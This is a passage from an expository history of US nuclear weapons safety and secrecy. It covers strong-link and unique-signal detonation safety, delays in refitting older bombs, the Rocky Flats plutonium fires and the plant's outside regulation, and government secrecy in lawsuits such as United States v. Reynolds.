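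A strong link opens only when it receives its own pattern of pulses, called a unique signal. In the 1960s Peurifoy had promoted replacing the simple 28-volt signal with such a code. Sandia National Laboratories' *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992) describes the signal's purpose as communicating unambiguously that someone intends to detonate the weapon. Many patterns have 24 steps. If each step were one of two kinds of pulse and an accident produced them at random, the chance of matching the whole pattern would be 1 in 2^24, or about 1 in 17 million. Pulses from damaged wires are not uniformly random, so engineers also avoid patterns that resemble natural electrical noise. Most strong links allow one attempt and lock after a wrong pulse.

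No barrier can withstand unlimited heat, so the system includes weak links, parts that the weapon needs in order to explode but that fail early in an accident. A common weak link is the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. Designers make it from materials that melt at a fairly low temperature, so that in a fuel fire it should fail before the strong links or the barrier do.

Insensitive high explosive addresses the separate danger of scattered plutonium. The Drell panel estimated that plutonium could contaminate about 100 square kilometers if a warhead's explosive detonates, compared with about one if the explosive only burns in a fire. Conventional explosive can detonate when it hits something at roughly 100 miles per hour, while the insensitive kind needs an impact at about 1,200. But the insensitive kind has only two thirds of the energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it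 must be bigger and heavier.

### How a fire can defeat two locks at once

The panel reported that it was confident, from tests and analysis, that one strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000. If two links fail independently, the chance of both failing is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is Walske's target for an accident.

If one accident in 10,000 causes a fire hot enough to destroy both links, the total risk rises to about 1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000, roughly 100 times the target. Adding a third link would hardly help if the same fire destroyed it too. But if the capacitor, acting as a weak link, survived only one in 1,000 of those fires, they would add just one chance in 10 million, and the total would fall to about 1.1 in a million.

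These figures are only illustrative, but the problem is real. In the first generation of the system, designers did not always place the capacitor close to the strong links. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that a local hot spot could have damaged a strong link while the capacitor still worked. Later designs used different kinds of mechanism for the two links, and some moved the safety device closer to the explosive. Jeffrey Brewer, a safety assessment engineer at Sandia, also emphasizes that each layer of protection needs causes of failure independent of the others. The Drell panel said it was physically impossible to confirm that a weapon met a one-in-a-million target for every contingency.

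### Peurifoy's campaign and the Fowler letter

Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious risk, and he proposed fitting the new system to the older bombs. Yet a few years earlier he had refused to approve publication of a report by Tom Brumleve, a Sandia engineer who wanted the laboratory to reform its approach to safety.

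Peurifoy first met resistance at his own laboratory, Sandia. At a briefing for its leaders in February 1974, two vice presidents argued that a refit would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would soon replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. In April, Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took the proposal to General Ernest Graves, who oversaw military applications at the AEC. Graves listened but did not support it.

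On 15 November 1974 Fowler put the warning in a formal letter to Graves, which some defense officials called "the Halloween letter". He recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon and replacing four others over the next ten years. Until that happened, he wanted the secretary of defense to know the risk of keeping such weapons ready for immediate takeoff, and the military to limit the practice to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

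Stevens describes the response as mostly delay disguised as requests for detailed studies. He was a participant with strong opinions, but he also records the objections inside Sandia, which makes his account more credible. The studies still had technical value, and he praised the work done in a joint review of the whole stockpile in 1975 and 1976.

### Reasons for resisting

Money and weight limited what engineers could do. The program for improving old weapons had a small budget, and officials gave priority to building new ones. Because officials expected to replace the old weapons, refitting them could seem wasteful. Replacement programs then fell behind schedule or ended, so the old weapons stayed in service.

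The military also worried about readiness. The first weapon with the new system, the B61-5 bomb, entered service in 1977. Aging F-4 fighters in Europe carried some of these bombs but had no equipment to send the unique signal in flight. The loading crew could have sent it on the ground, as late as possible. The Air Force chose to bypass the device during loading, so those bombs stood on peacetime alert with one of their two main safety features switched off.

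Some officials doubted that the danger justified the trouble. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group critical of spending at the weapons laboratories, later argued that safety upgrades bought far less protection per dollar than other federal safety programs. No American weapon had caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and most old weapons would never be in a fire. But the calculation depends on the chance of an extremely destructive event, and nobody could measure that chance. Stevens wrote that the public should understand that the risk "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

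Both sides used this uncertainty. In 1989 Robert Barker, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic matters, required new safety studies to estimate numerical probabilities. Sandia's specialists had long argued that burned electronics were too unpredictable for such estimates. The requirement could therefore leave a weapon in service while experts argued about its risk. The Drell panel later recommended putting the burden of proof on those who said a weapon was safe.

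### Could one weapon set off another?

Engineers also feared that if the conventional explosive in one weapon detonated, the blast might set off other weapons beside it. They called this POPCORN. One-point safety does not fully address it, because it covers a detonation that starts at one point, and fragments from a neighboring explosion might strike a weapon in several places at once.

In 1960, after a question from the military, Los Alamos found that the effect was possible with certain bombs carried together on an aircraft. The first explosion could be an accident, or soldiers could cause it deliberately by destroying their weapons to prevent their capture. In 1964, the Army raised the problem of destroying many weapons at a storage site. Sandia offered to develop a system that would fire the demolition charges at intervals, but the Army did not accept.

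In June 1975 Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that designed the nuclear parts, told the government in a letter that new analysis suggested "there may be a problem". A task group restudied storage arrangements and reported in September 1977. Stevens cites the letter as an example of laboratories reporting a possible fault that critics could have blamed on them. The National Security Archive notes that the American debate about POPCORN is still little known, although people have discussed the problem in connection with British weapons.

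### A missile on burning bombers

The SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile carried on B-52 bombers, became the greatest concern. Its warhead had neither the new safety system nor insensitive explosive. Crews on alert regularly practiced starting their engines with the missiles aboard. The Drell panel was especially worried about a fire during such a drill or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber near the runway. Either accident could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion.

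In September 1980, in the same week as the missile accident at Damascus, an engine caught fire on a B-52 carrying SRAMs on alert at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. The fire burned for about three hours. No plutonium escaped, partly because a strong wind happened to keep the flames away from the weapons.

The missiles stayed on alert for almost ten more years. In February 1988 Peurifoy wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of DOE's weapons program, asking him to arrange for the top interagency weapons council to hear Sandia's concerns. He got no reply. The next month Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with DOE's under secretary, Joseph Salgado, who referred him back to Wade. A year later Welber signed another warning. To preserve good relations, he had softened the draft and addressed it to Wade instead of Wade's superior, but Wade did not reply.

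### How long the repairs took

By 1973 engineers had the technical means to improve the stockpile, but the military did not begin modifying old weapons until 1984. The SRAM-A came off alert in June 1990, more than 15 years after Fowler's letter and 22 years after Walske set his targets. At the start of 1990, about 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had the new electrical safety system, and 25 percent had insensitive explosive. Plummer and Greenwood reported in 1998 that the oldest weapons still had no strong links that required a unique signal.

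Some repairs went much faster. In one test, Sandia ran very high currents through a circuit board used in the new warhead for the Walleye bomb. Charring and splattered metal connected circuits that should have stayed separate. About five units had been built, and Sandia's managers immediately urged the government to recall them and stop production. Engineers added fuses to prevent such currents. The Drell panel also praised the quick correction of a serious problem in nuclear artillery shells.

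The same secrecy rules covered these quick repairs and the slow ones, so classification alone cannot explain the delay. The Walleye fix was small, and the weapon had not yet been deployed. Refitting the bomber weapons would have cost more and interfered with alert duty, and Sandia had no authority to order it. The officials who could order it had known about the danger since 1974. Classification contributed by letting them postpone a decision without defending the delay in public.

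### What finally got the missiles off alert

Insiders found the fault and kept raising it. Sandia staff had briefed about 5,000 people on the hazards by 1990. But the briefings did not get the SRAM-A taken off alert, and Peurifoy needed help from people who could bypass his superiors.

Some of that help came from reviewers with clearances. In 1985 a presidential task group called it "distressing" that modifications had taken until 1984. In July 1988 a DOE panel under Gordon Moe, a defense consultant, warned that the potential for an accident would stay "unacceptably high" until officials resolved the outstanding problems. Moe's firm did much of its business with the military, so he was not fully independent of the people he criticized. According to Stevens, Moe's persistence over the SRAM-A displeased military clients, and he left the firm.

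Congress became involved partly by chance. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague and stopped at Sandia, where he heard Peurifoy's briefing. Glenn was about to see the new energy secretary, James Watkins, and promised to raise the subject. Moe then got a contract to brief Watkins and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, and insisted that Peurifoy attend. Peurifoy's immediate superior refused to approve the trip, and Sandia's president wanted him at a staff meeting, but they eventually let him travel.

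In the spring of 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories testified to Congress that they were concerned about the missile. On 25 May the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep it on alert. Within about two weeks Cheney ordered the missiles off the alert bombers, and the House committee appointed the Drell panel. In July a joint military and DOE study found the missile's safety inadequate. In December Cheney made the ban on loading it in peacetime permanent.

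The missile stayed on alert through years of private warnings and came off alert soon after a newspaper described the dispute, which is strong evidence that publicity sped up the decision. Stevens dismisses the idea that the laboratory directors settled the matter and emphasizes persistence, luck and a leak to the press. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group critical of the weapons program, credited the briefings, two scientific reviews and "one journalist's expose" in a 2019 tribute to Peurifoy.

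Publicity was probably not the only cause. Cheney had other information about the missile, and the joint safety study was already under way. The Cold War was also ending, which made it easier to take weapons off alert. The Drell panel had only just begun work, so it cannot have caused the June decision.

The panel's members, Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, had access to classified information but did not run the weapons program. They found that officers from the service using a weapon usually dominated the groups that reviewed its safety, which meant that being candid could hurt those officers' careers. They recommended separate teams to challenge each design and an advisory committee reporting directly to the secretaries of defense and energy.

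The panel also questioned the W88, a new warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. Its designers had chosen conventional explosive in 1983 to preserve the missile's range with a full load. Insensitive explosive would have meant a smaller explosive yield, a range perhaps 10 percent shorter, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. The warheads sat around a rocket motor that could detonate. New three-dimensional computer calculations had also shown that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than experts had believed, so the panel wanted the government to reconsider the design.

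### What remains secret

Some of this history is still classified, for varying reasons. According to the National Security Archive, reviewers found that a knowledgeable crew member could have launched the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile, without authority by tampering with metal shields around its circuits. Publishing this flaw before the Navy repaired it would have been dangerous. Richard Shay, a civilian reviewer at the AEC, judged the Navy's proposed correction insufficient. Even without public pressure, his objection forced the Navy to make further changes costing millions of dollars.

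The cuts to Stevens's account of Goldsboro are harder to justify. A 1997 classification guide classified any detail about a weapon accident that went beyond an official summary. Stevens therefore left his comments on the recovered bombs out of the less restricted version of his history. The National Security Archive requested that version in March 2014 and published a censored copy in November 2022. Between those dates, DOE released fuller versions of Sandia's 1961 reports on the accident. Parts of Stevens's comments could still reveal something sensitive about the bombs' design, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

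The Drell panel also put its judgments of individual weapons in a classified section, but *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, an unclassified report to Congress, graded every weapon in the stockpile from A to D on its safety features. Members of Congress and the public could use those grades to ask why a particular weapon was still in service, without learning how to build or disable it.

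## Rocky Flats and outside regulation of the US weapons plants

The plutonium cores of American warheads came from Rocky Flats, a factory northwest of Denver that had serious fires in 1957 and 1969. Officials told its neighbors little about the danger until independent chemists found plutonium in the local soil. Over the next two decades, courts, Congress and the states took away part of the government's right to police its own weapons plants, but it kept the right to write its own nuclear safety rules.

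### A metal that can catch fire by itself

From 1952 to 1989 Rocky Flats cast, rolled and machined plutonium into these cores, known as pits. Dow Chemical ran the plant until 1975, and Rockwell International ran it from then until the end of 1989. According to Albright and O'Neill's *The Lessons of Nuclear Secrecy at Rocky Flats*, the government would not publicly confirm at the time of the first fire that the plant handled plutonium.

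Plutonium gives off heat as it reacts with oxygen. A solid block reacts slowly, but chips and shavings have so much surface for their weight that they can ignite in ordinary air. They burn without smoke, smell or flame until something else catches fire. ChemRisk's *Task 3&4 Final Draft Report* (1992), part of a Colorado study of releases from Rocky Flats, cites 623 reportable fires, most of them small, from 1955 to 1974, including 387 in plutonium areas.

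Workers handled plutonium in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with windows and built-in rubber gloves. Fans kept the pressure inside lower than in the room, so any leak drew air inward, and pulled the exhaust through filters that trapped plutonium dust. This protected the workers, but the Plexiglas windows could burn, and the airflow could feed a fire and carry it to the filters.

### The fire of 1957

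At about 10:10 p.m. on 11 September 1957, two watchmen saw flames coming from a glovebox in Building 71. Scraps left over from casting had ignited by themselves, perhaps 20 or 30 minutes earlier. Firefighters tried carbon dioxide, which had no effect. They were wary of water because it could start a chain reaction in plutonium that would be safe when dry. At 10:37 they used water anyway, and the fire in the room was out within a minute.

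By then the exhaust system was burning too. Someone had ordered the fans to high speed at 10:25 to clear the smoke, and the stronger draft fanned the flames. The main exhaust went through a single bank of 620 filters, of a type that people at the plant had long known could burn. Investigators wrote that no other filter on the market trapped plutonium well enough. At 10:39 unburned gases exploded in the exhaust system and knocked out the fans. Firefighters brought the filter fire under control at 2 a.m.

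Estimates of how much plutonium went up the stack vary widely. In *Report of December 8, 1997 Workshop*, O'Neill (1998) describes how Paul Voillequé, a researcher on the Colorado study, reconstructed the release from plant records. Voillequé estimated that the fire had involved 9 to 18 kilograms of plutonium and that about 130 grams had collected in the main filters beforehand. His result depended heavily on how quickly the filters failed. Three of his scenarios gave median releases of 80, 200 and 240 grams, and a fourth, which he considered unrealistic, gave 320. *The 1969 Rocky Flats Fire*, a presentation by a fire engineer (Campbell, 2022), puts the release at 4 to 25 grams. Albright and O'Neill write that nobody told the public or the Colorado government that a major release had occurred.

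### What the plant learned and what it ignored

After the 1957 fire, the plant switched to glass-fiber filters and arranged them in at least two successive stages, but it did much less to stop a fire from starting or spreading. Gloveboxes still had Plexiglas windows. Twelve years after the fire, the main production floor of Building 776, a newer plutonium building, had no working sprinklers, although workers were installing them. The standard instructions still treated water as a last resort, even though it had put out the 1957 glovebox fire after carbon dioxide failed.

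A smaller fire in October 1965 was another warning. A worker clearing a blocked drain struck plutonium debris with a steel punch, starting a flash fire that spread contamination through a room where about 400 people worked without respirators. By one count, 25 of them had between 1 and 17 times the permissible amount of plutonium in their lungs afterward.

In 1968 Rocky Flats spent $3.5 million on neutron shielding to reduce its workers' radiation doses, using about 1.17 million pounds of Plexiglas and Benelex, a dense wood-fiber board. The shielding worked, but it put large amounts of combustible material along the production lines and kept heat from reaching the detectors meant to warn of burning plutonium.

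### The fire of 1969

On Sunday, 11 May 1969, a briquette of pressed plutonium chips apparently ignited in one of the new shielded storage cabinets. It had been burning for a long time when the alarm sounded at 2:27 p.m. Fire spread from the cabinet to the glovebox windows and moved west along the production line until smoke clogged the ventilation filters there. A second ventilation system then took over and reversed the airflow, pulling the fire back east, into an overhead conveyor and on to another line. Conveyors linked several hundred gloveboxes, with few barriers between them.

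Carbon dioxide failed again, and within ten minutes the fire captain decided to use water. His crew could see almost nothing through the black smoke, and burning plutonium threw off showers of sparks when the water hit it. They had the fire under control at about 6:40 p.m., although parts of it flared up again during the night. One firefighter inhaled a significant amount of plutonium.

No chain reaction occurred. Campbell credits the cautious spacing of the plutonium, short bursts of water and the hard crust that formed on the wet, burning metal, but he concludes that overall the plant was lucky. He reports that plutonium supplied less than 5 percent of the heat. About half came from the Plexiglas windows, and most of the rest came from shielding and gloves.

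The better filters probably spared Denver a much larger release. The fire damaged all four stages of one filter system, but only part of the last, and the roof held. Campbell puts the release at 0.14 to 0.9 grams, far less than even the low estimate for 1957. General Edward Giller, the AEC's director of military applications, told Congress in 1970 that if the firefighters had failed, "hundreds of square miles could be involved in radiation exposure and cleanup."

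The plant had no plan for such an emergency. Its nuclear safety planner told investigators that serious contamination outside the fence was impossible, and that if it were possible, the plant should be somewhere else. Nobody set up roadblocks outside the plant during the fire, and local authorities heard about the fire only later.

Albright and O'Neill blame secrecy and the pressure to produce for the neglect of the lessons of the 1957 fire. Dow ran the plant during both fires and had investigated the first, so secrecy cannot have hidden those lessons from the plant itself. Self-regulation is a more direct explanation. Building 776 did not meet the AEC's own minimum fire standards, according to Campbell. Only the AEC could enforce those standards, but it also owned the building and needed the pits. Its investigators also found that the plant had "no one centralized safety organization with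 appropriate responsibility" for judging overall safety. Secrecy contributed by keeping fire officials and other outsiders from asking why such a building was in use.

After the 1969 fire, the plant installed sprinklers and fire barriers, stored plutonium in containers with tight lids and filled production gloveboxes with nitrogen. *Rocky Flats Plant Fires (1957 and 1969)* (Schreiber and Clark, 2021) also traces two new plutonium buildings designed for fire safety, one at Rocky Flats and one at Los Alamos, to that fire. The AEC made or began these changes under its own authority. The cost of the damage, which it first estimated at $45 million, gave it a strong reason to act.

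### Plutonium in the soil

Edward Martell, a radiochemist in Boulder, saw the smoke. Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship, a group critical of the plant, recounts that he and other scientists asked officials to test the surrounding soil. The officials refused, so Martell and his colleague Stuart Poet collected samples themselves. *Plutonium and Public Health* (Geesaman, 1972) points out that they found far more plutonium than the plant's measured releases could explain.

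Outsiders needed no clearance to test public land around Rocky Flats for plutonium, only a shovel and a good laboratory. Hanford's radioactive iodine had decayed long before outsiders could measure it, but plutonium stays radioactive for thousands of years.

In February 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) sent its own laboratory to check the soil around Rocky Flats for plutonium. *Plutonium in Soil Around the Rocky Flats Plant* (1970) gives the AEC's results from 33 sites up to 40 miles away. The highest reading outside the plant was about 2,000 millicuries per square kilometer, roughly 1,300 times the estimated 1.5 from worldwide bomb-test fallout. The AEC's scientists could clearly trace the plant's plutonium for only about eight miles, but *A September 11th Catastrophe You’ve Probably Never Heard About*, a magazine article reposted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, says the study confirmed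 contamination as far as 30 miles away. The article also reports that officials then admitted that plutonium had left the site and that they had known this for years.

Martell had been right about the plutonium, but the 1969 fire was not the main source. The contamination stretched east, while the wind during the fire had blown mostly toward the south-southwest. The AEC's scientists blamed drums of waste oil that Dow had stored in an open field since 1958. The field eventually held more than 5,000 drums, most of them containing plutonium. A 1971 Dow report dates the first leak to July 1959. In 1970, Dow had told the head of Colorado's health department that it realized in 1964 that a few drums were leaking.

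Technical failures and tight budgets caused much of the delay in dealing with the drums. The plant had no good way to process the oil. A still built from surplus equipment corroded within months, and its replacement needed years of modification. Workers removed the drums in 1967 and 1968, leaving the contaminated soil bare. Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship's *903 Area*, a copy of a state summary, reports that five windstorms the following winter caused most of the contamination outside the plant. The median estimate of the plutonium carried away is 52 grams.

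The plant finished covering the field with asphalt in November 1969, before Martell's findings became public, so the publicity did not cause that repair. Publicity in the early 1960s, when staff knew about the leaks and kept adding drums, might have prompted one. By 1970 most of the damage was done. ATSDR's *Rocky Flats Environmental Technology Site*, a federal health assessment, concludes that more than 99.9 percent of the plant's airborne plutonium escaped between 1953 and 1969. It also concludes that residents' exposures were too low to harm them, based partly on models and partly on studies of cancer rates that found no clear link to living near the plant. A local health official, Carl Johnson, had reported a marked rise in cancer after the 1957 fire.

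### How DOE lost part of its authority

Martell's work embarrassed the AEC, but the agency remained in charge of its own plants. The first large legal change came from Tennessee. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge had used mercury to separate lithium for hydrogen bombs. In May 1983, after a local newspaper requested the records, DOE released a 1977 report that put the mercury lost or unaccounted for at about 2.4 million pounds. Poor bookkeeping may explain some of that figure, but a large quantity had gone into a creek that runs through the city.

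Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued DOE, which argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted Y-12 from the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste. In *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984), a federal judge ruled that the waste law did apply, except to the nuclear materials that the Atomic Energy Act already covered. Federal and state environmental officials could then require permits for chemical waste at a nuclear weapons plant.

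Reactor safety became a public issue after Chernobyl and Hanford's disclosures, both in 1986. In the autumn of 1988, congressional committees released a DuPont memo that listed 30 significant reactor incidents at Savannah River since 1957. DuPont said it had told the government's local office about them, but senior DOE officials in Washington said they had not known. If both were telling the truth, the information had stopped inside the agency that was supposed to regulate the reactors, even though its officials were allowed to see it.

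Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) that September, just before the memo came out. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a DOE presentation (Sosson, 2026), attributes the decision to growing concern about how well DOE was protecting workers and the public. The board's own technical staff investigate the weapons plants.

In June 1989 FBI and Environmental Protection Agency agents raided Rocky Flats to investigate suspected environmental crimes. The search would have had a much weaker legal basis before *LEAF v. Hodel*, because many of the allegations concerned hazardous waste. In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten violations of waste and water-pollution laws and agreed to pay an $18.5 million fine.

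The grand jurors wanted to charge individual employees of Rockwell and DOE. The prosecutors refused and settled with the company. The jurors then wrote their own report, which the judge declined to release in full, and a Denver weekly published parts of a leaked copy. Grand jury secrecy rules prevented the jurors from explaining themselves. These rules are unrelated to classification but had a similar effect on the public.

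In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine federal agencies for past violations of the hazardous waste law. Congress reversed the result that October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states fine a federal weapons plant as they would a private factory.

These changes mostly concerned chemicals and water. DOE still writes the nuclear safety rules for its own plants and enforces them on its contractors. According to Sosson's presentation, the law describes the secretary of energy as "operator and regulator" of the weapons facilities. DOE must respond publicly to the safety board's recommendations but does not have to follow them, according to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor.

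### Did outside oversight make the plants safer?

Some of the best evidence comes from the two buildings that had burned. In August 1995 the board wrote to DOE about structural decay in Buildings 771 and 776/777. The problems were known or visible, but neither DOE nor its contractor had recognized what they meant for safety. DOE agreed that its system for finding and correcting faults had failed, and added that other aging plants might have the same weakness. The board's advantage was its independence from the organization that had grown used to the buildings, not special instruments or secret data.

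The board intervened again in 2003, after a glovebox fire during the dismantling of Rocky Flats. It found that the contractor had planned the job using generic instructions that did not suit that glovebox, and it demanded a plan to correct the problems. DNFSB (2003) noted that some controls had already improved since the board's first letter that July. In these cases, outsiders found faults that insiders had missed or tolerated. The cases cannot establish how much the board reduced accident rates, because DOE was changing its own practices during the same years. Campbell, for instance, credits the nuclear industry's much better fire record to the programs that followed the 1969 fire.

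The case against outside regulation is that it adds cost and delay. Rocky Flats stopped making pits in 1989 and never resumed, which left the United States unable to produce them in quantity for decades. The raid and the new environmental rules contributed, but DOE also had its own safety concerns about restarting the plant, and the end of the Cold War soon removed much of the demand for new warheads. Poor safety could also interrupt production, as it did under full self-regulation in 1969, when a fire stopped the plant from making pits for several months.

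In the late 1990s DOE and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested outside regulation at three DOE facilities. The commission thought it could take over regulation without great difficulty or expense, but DOE decided that the benefits would not justify the cost. Each agency had an interest in the conclusion it reached. Congress left DOE responsible for nuclear safety at the weapons plants.

### A safety board with one member

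In May 2018 DOE issued an order restricting the board's access. The order excluded facilities DOE considered less hazardous, let officials withhold documents they were still discussing, and routed the board's contacts with contractors through DOE. These restrictions did not depend on classification, since the board's inspectors could hold clearances. Congress responded in December 2019 by strengthening the board's legal right to information, and DOE replaced the order the following year.

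Less helpfully, the same law barred members from staying past the end of their terms in most cases, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The board is supposed to have five members and needs three for a quorum. It had not had all five since before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), and the chair's retirement in January 2025 left only two. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that Thomas Summers's departure in October left Patricia Lee as the only member. Her term runs until October 2027. GAO also describes earlier reviews that blamed quarrels among the members for making the board less effective, so its problems were not all due to presidents failing to fill seats.

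The board's staff have kept working. Before he left, Summers gave senior officials the authority to require reports from DOE. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes a board report that October on the plutonium building at Los Alamos, which the AEC had designed after the 1969 fire. But GAO warned, according to The Spokesman-Review, that after a year without a quorum the board would lose its power to make formal recommendations and could offer only nonbinding advice. That year ended in early 2026. Formal recommendations had never bound DOE either, but the secretary had to accept or reject them publicly.

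In January 2026 NPR reported that DOE had rewritten a set of its nuclear safety directives and shared them with reactor companies without publishing them. The directives were for a program of experimental reactors, not for the weapons plants, but DOE regulates both and did not need an outside regulator's approval to change the rules.

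## Secrecy as a defense in court

People who believe a government program has harmed them can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. In an American civil case, each side can make the other hand over documents, answer written questions and produce witnesses to testify under oath. This process, called discovery, can reveal faults that nobody outside the program knew about. The prospect of paying damages also gives the program a reason to correct them.

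Secrecy can interfere with a lawsuit at several points. People who never learn that they were exposed do not sue, and those who find out decades later may discover that the witnesses have died. The government can withhold evidence or claim immunity for decisions that the law leaves to its officials. If the two sides settle confidentially, as they did in the last Hanford downwinder cases, the plaintiffs may receive money, but no court rules on who was at fault.

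### The bomber crash at Waycross

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people aboard. Three of the dead were civilian engineers. Their widows sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, a 1946 law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

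The Air Force refused to release the papers. Its secretary, Thomas Finletter, filed a formal claim of privilege, and its top lawyer, Reginald Harmon, swore that releasing them would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. Harmon offered to let the survivors testify about anything that was not classified. The trial judge ordered the Air Force to show him the papers so he could check them for secrets. When it refused, he treated its negligence as established and awarded damages, and an appeals court upheld his ruling.

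In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment by six votes to three. It ruled that the head of a department must personally consider the matter before claiming the privilege. A judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. If the circumstances alone persuade the judge that this danger exists, the judge should not insist on reading the document, even in private. The judge should examine the claim more closely when the plaintiff badly needs the document, but that need cannot override a valid claim.

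The majority thought the widows should have questioned the survivors, since nothing suggested that the electronic equipment had caused the crash. But if the equipment had nothing to do with the fire, the Air Force could probably have removed the references to it and released the rest. The survivors could describe the flight but might not have known what the mechanics had failed to do before it. The widows then settled for 75 percent of the original award, or $170,000 in total, according to the ABA Journal's *A State Secrets Doctrine Is Born on March 9, 1953*.

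### Did the accident report contain secrets?

The Air Force declassified the report in 1996. Judith Palya Loether, a daughter of one of the engineers, learned in 2000 that such records were available and ordered them. The Center for Effective Government's *Government Lied in Landmark Secrecy Case* (2003) describes more than 250 pages that blame poor maintenance and training. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Original state secrets case papers not fraud on court*, the papers mention "secret electronic gear" but give no details. The families concluded that the Air Force had lied to protect itself.

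The government replied that details that look trivial today could have been sensitive in 1950. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), the Third Circuit listed examples from the report, such as the name of the squadron running the project and the project's need for a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. The court noted how hard it is to know, 50 years later, what would have interested a Soviet spy, but it did not decide whether these details were really secret.

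They did not have to, because the families were trying to prove fraud on the court. The Supreme Court had refused to reopen the case in June 2003, so the families sued in Philadelphia to set aside the settlement. They had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that an officer of the court had intentionally deceived the court. The outcome depended on what "its" meant in Finletter's objection to disclosing the airplane's "mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The families argued that "its" referred to the secret equipment. The judges thought it more naturally referred to the bomber, as the widows' lawyers had read it in their original brief to the Supreme Court. On that reading, Finletter had claimed privilege over the workings of the B-29, which a report on an engine fire would obviously discuss. The families lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their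 appeal in 2006.

Finletter's claim may therefore have been honest, but that did not oblige the courts to accept it without reading the report. According to the Federation of American Scientists' description of his book, the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues that the justices could have ruled for the widows or had a judge read the report privately. That judge would have seen that it contained little about the equipment and a lot about negligence.

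Keeping accident reports out of court may also improve safety, since mechanics and crews may speak more frankly if nobody can use their statements in a lawsuit. Secrecy did not stop the Air Force from investigating the crash and identifying its own failings, but it spared the Air Force from having to answer for them in public.

### Secrets kept for fear of lawsuits

In a memo on medical experiments dated 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC wrote that no document should be released if it mentioned experiments on humans and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Such documents were to be classified "secret", according to the Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994).

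Officials worried about wartime experiments in which doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium. In December 1946, a medical officer recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients, since the existing rules allowed it. A declassification officer at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) overruled him in February 1947, warning of "a devastating lawsuit". In July, scientific directors at Argonne National Laboratory advised that releasing the reports would not harm the national interest, but the AEC still refused to release them. A fuller report from 1950 became the basis for many plutonium safety procedures, yet the public could not obtain it until 1971.

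The practice also affected research on workers' health. ACHRE, the presidential committee on radiation experiments, found that the AEC's insurance and public relations staff reviewed medical papers before release until at least April 1949. In 1948 the insurance staff remarked that one paper "might arouse some claim consciousness on the part of former employees", but they could not say that publishing it would unjustifiably harm the AEC.

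ACHRE concluded in 1995 that officials had privately cited public relations and legal liability as reasons for secrecy while publicly saying that only national security justified it. The committee acknowledged that some officials may have sincerely believed that bad publicity could endanger national security by weakening support for the weapons program. It also found that, after about 1950, the government rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people.

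The committee found in its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* that in a few cases the government's concealment had kept subjects and their families from seeking redress. It recommended that they receive a personal apology and compensation. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the committee also judged that the radiation had probably done less harm than the secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public. That comparison is partly a guess, because the committee could find only fragments of the records for most of the nearly 4,000 experiments it identified.

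### The Nevada sheep

In the spring of 1953 the AEC exploded 11 nuclear devices at its Nevada test site. About 11,700 sheep were grazing north and east of the site, and 1,420 ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs died that spring and summer. Their owners sued in 1955. Judge Sherman Christensen found that the AEC had been negligent because it had not warned the herders or checked where the sheep were. But government experts testified that fallout could not have killed the animals and blamed malnutrition, cold and disease, and Christensen ruled for the government in 1956.

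After congressional hearings in 1979 released previously classified documents, the ranchers returned to Judge Christensen in the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah. In *Bulloch v. United States* (1982), he ruled that the government had committed fraud on his court. He relied heavily on a 1952 report about an AEC experiment at Hanford, in which researchers fed radioactive iodine to pregnant ewes. In one of the higher-dose groups, four of nine lambs were stillborn and the rest weighed about half as much as normal lambs. A Utah veterinarian had described the ranchers' lambs in much the same way. The AEC had given the ranchers a comparison of the Hanford and Utah sheep that found no similar radiation damage and mentioned the lamb report only in its references.

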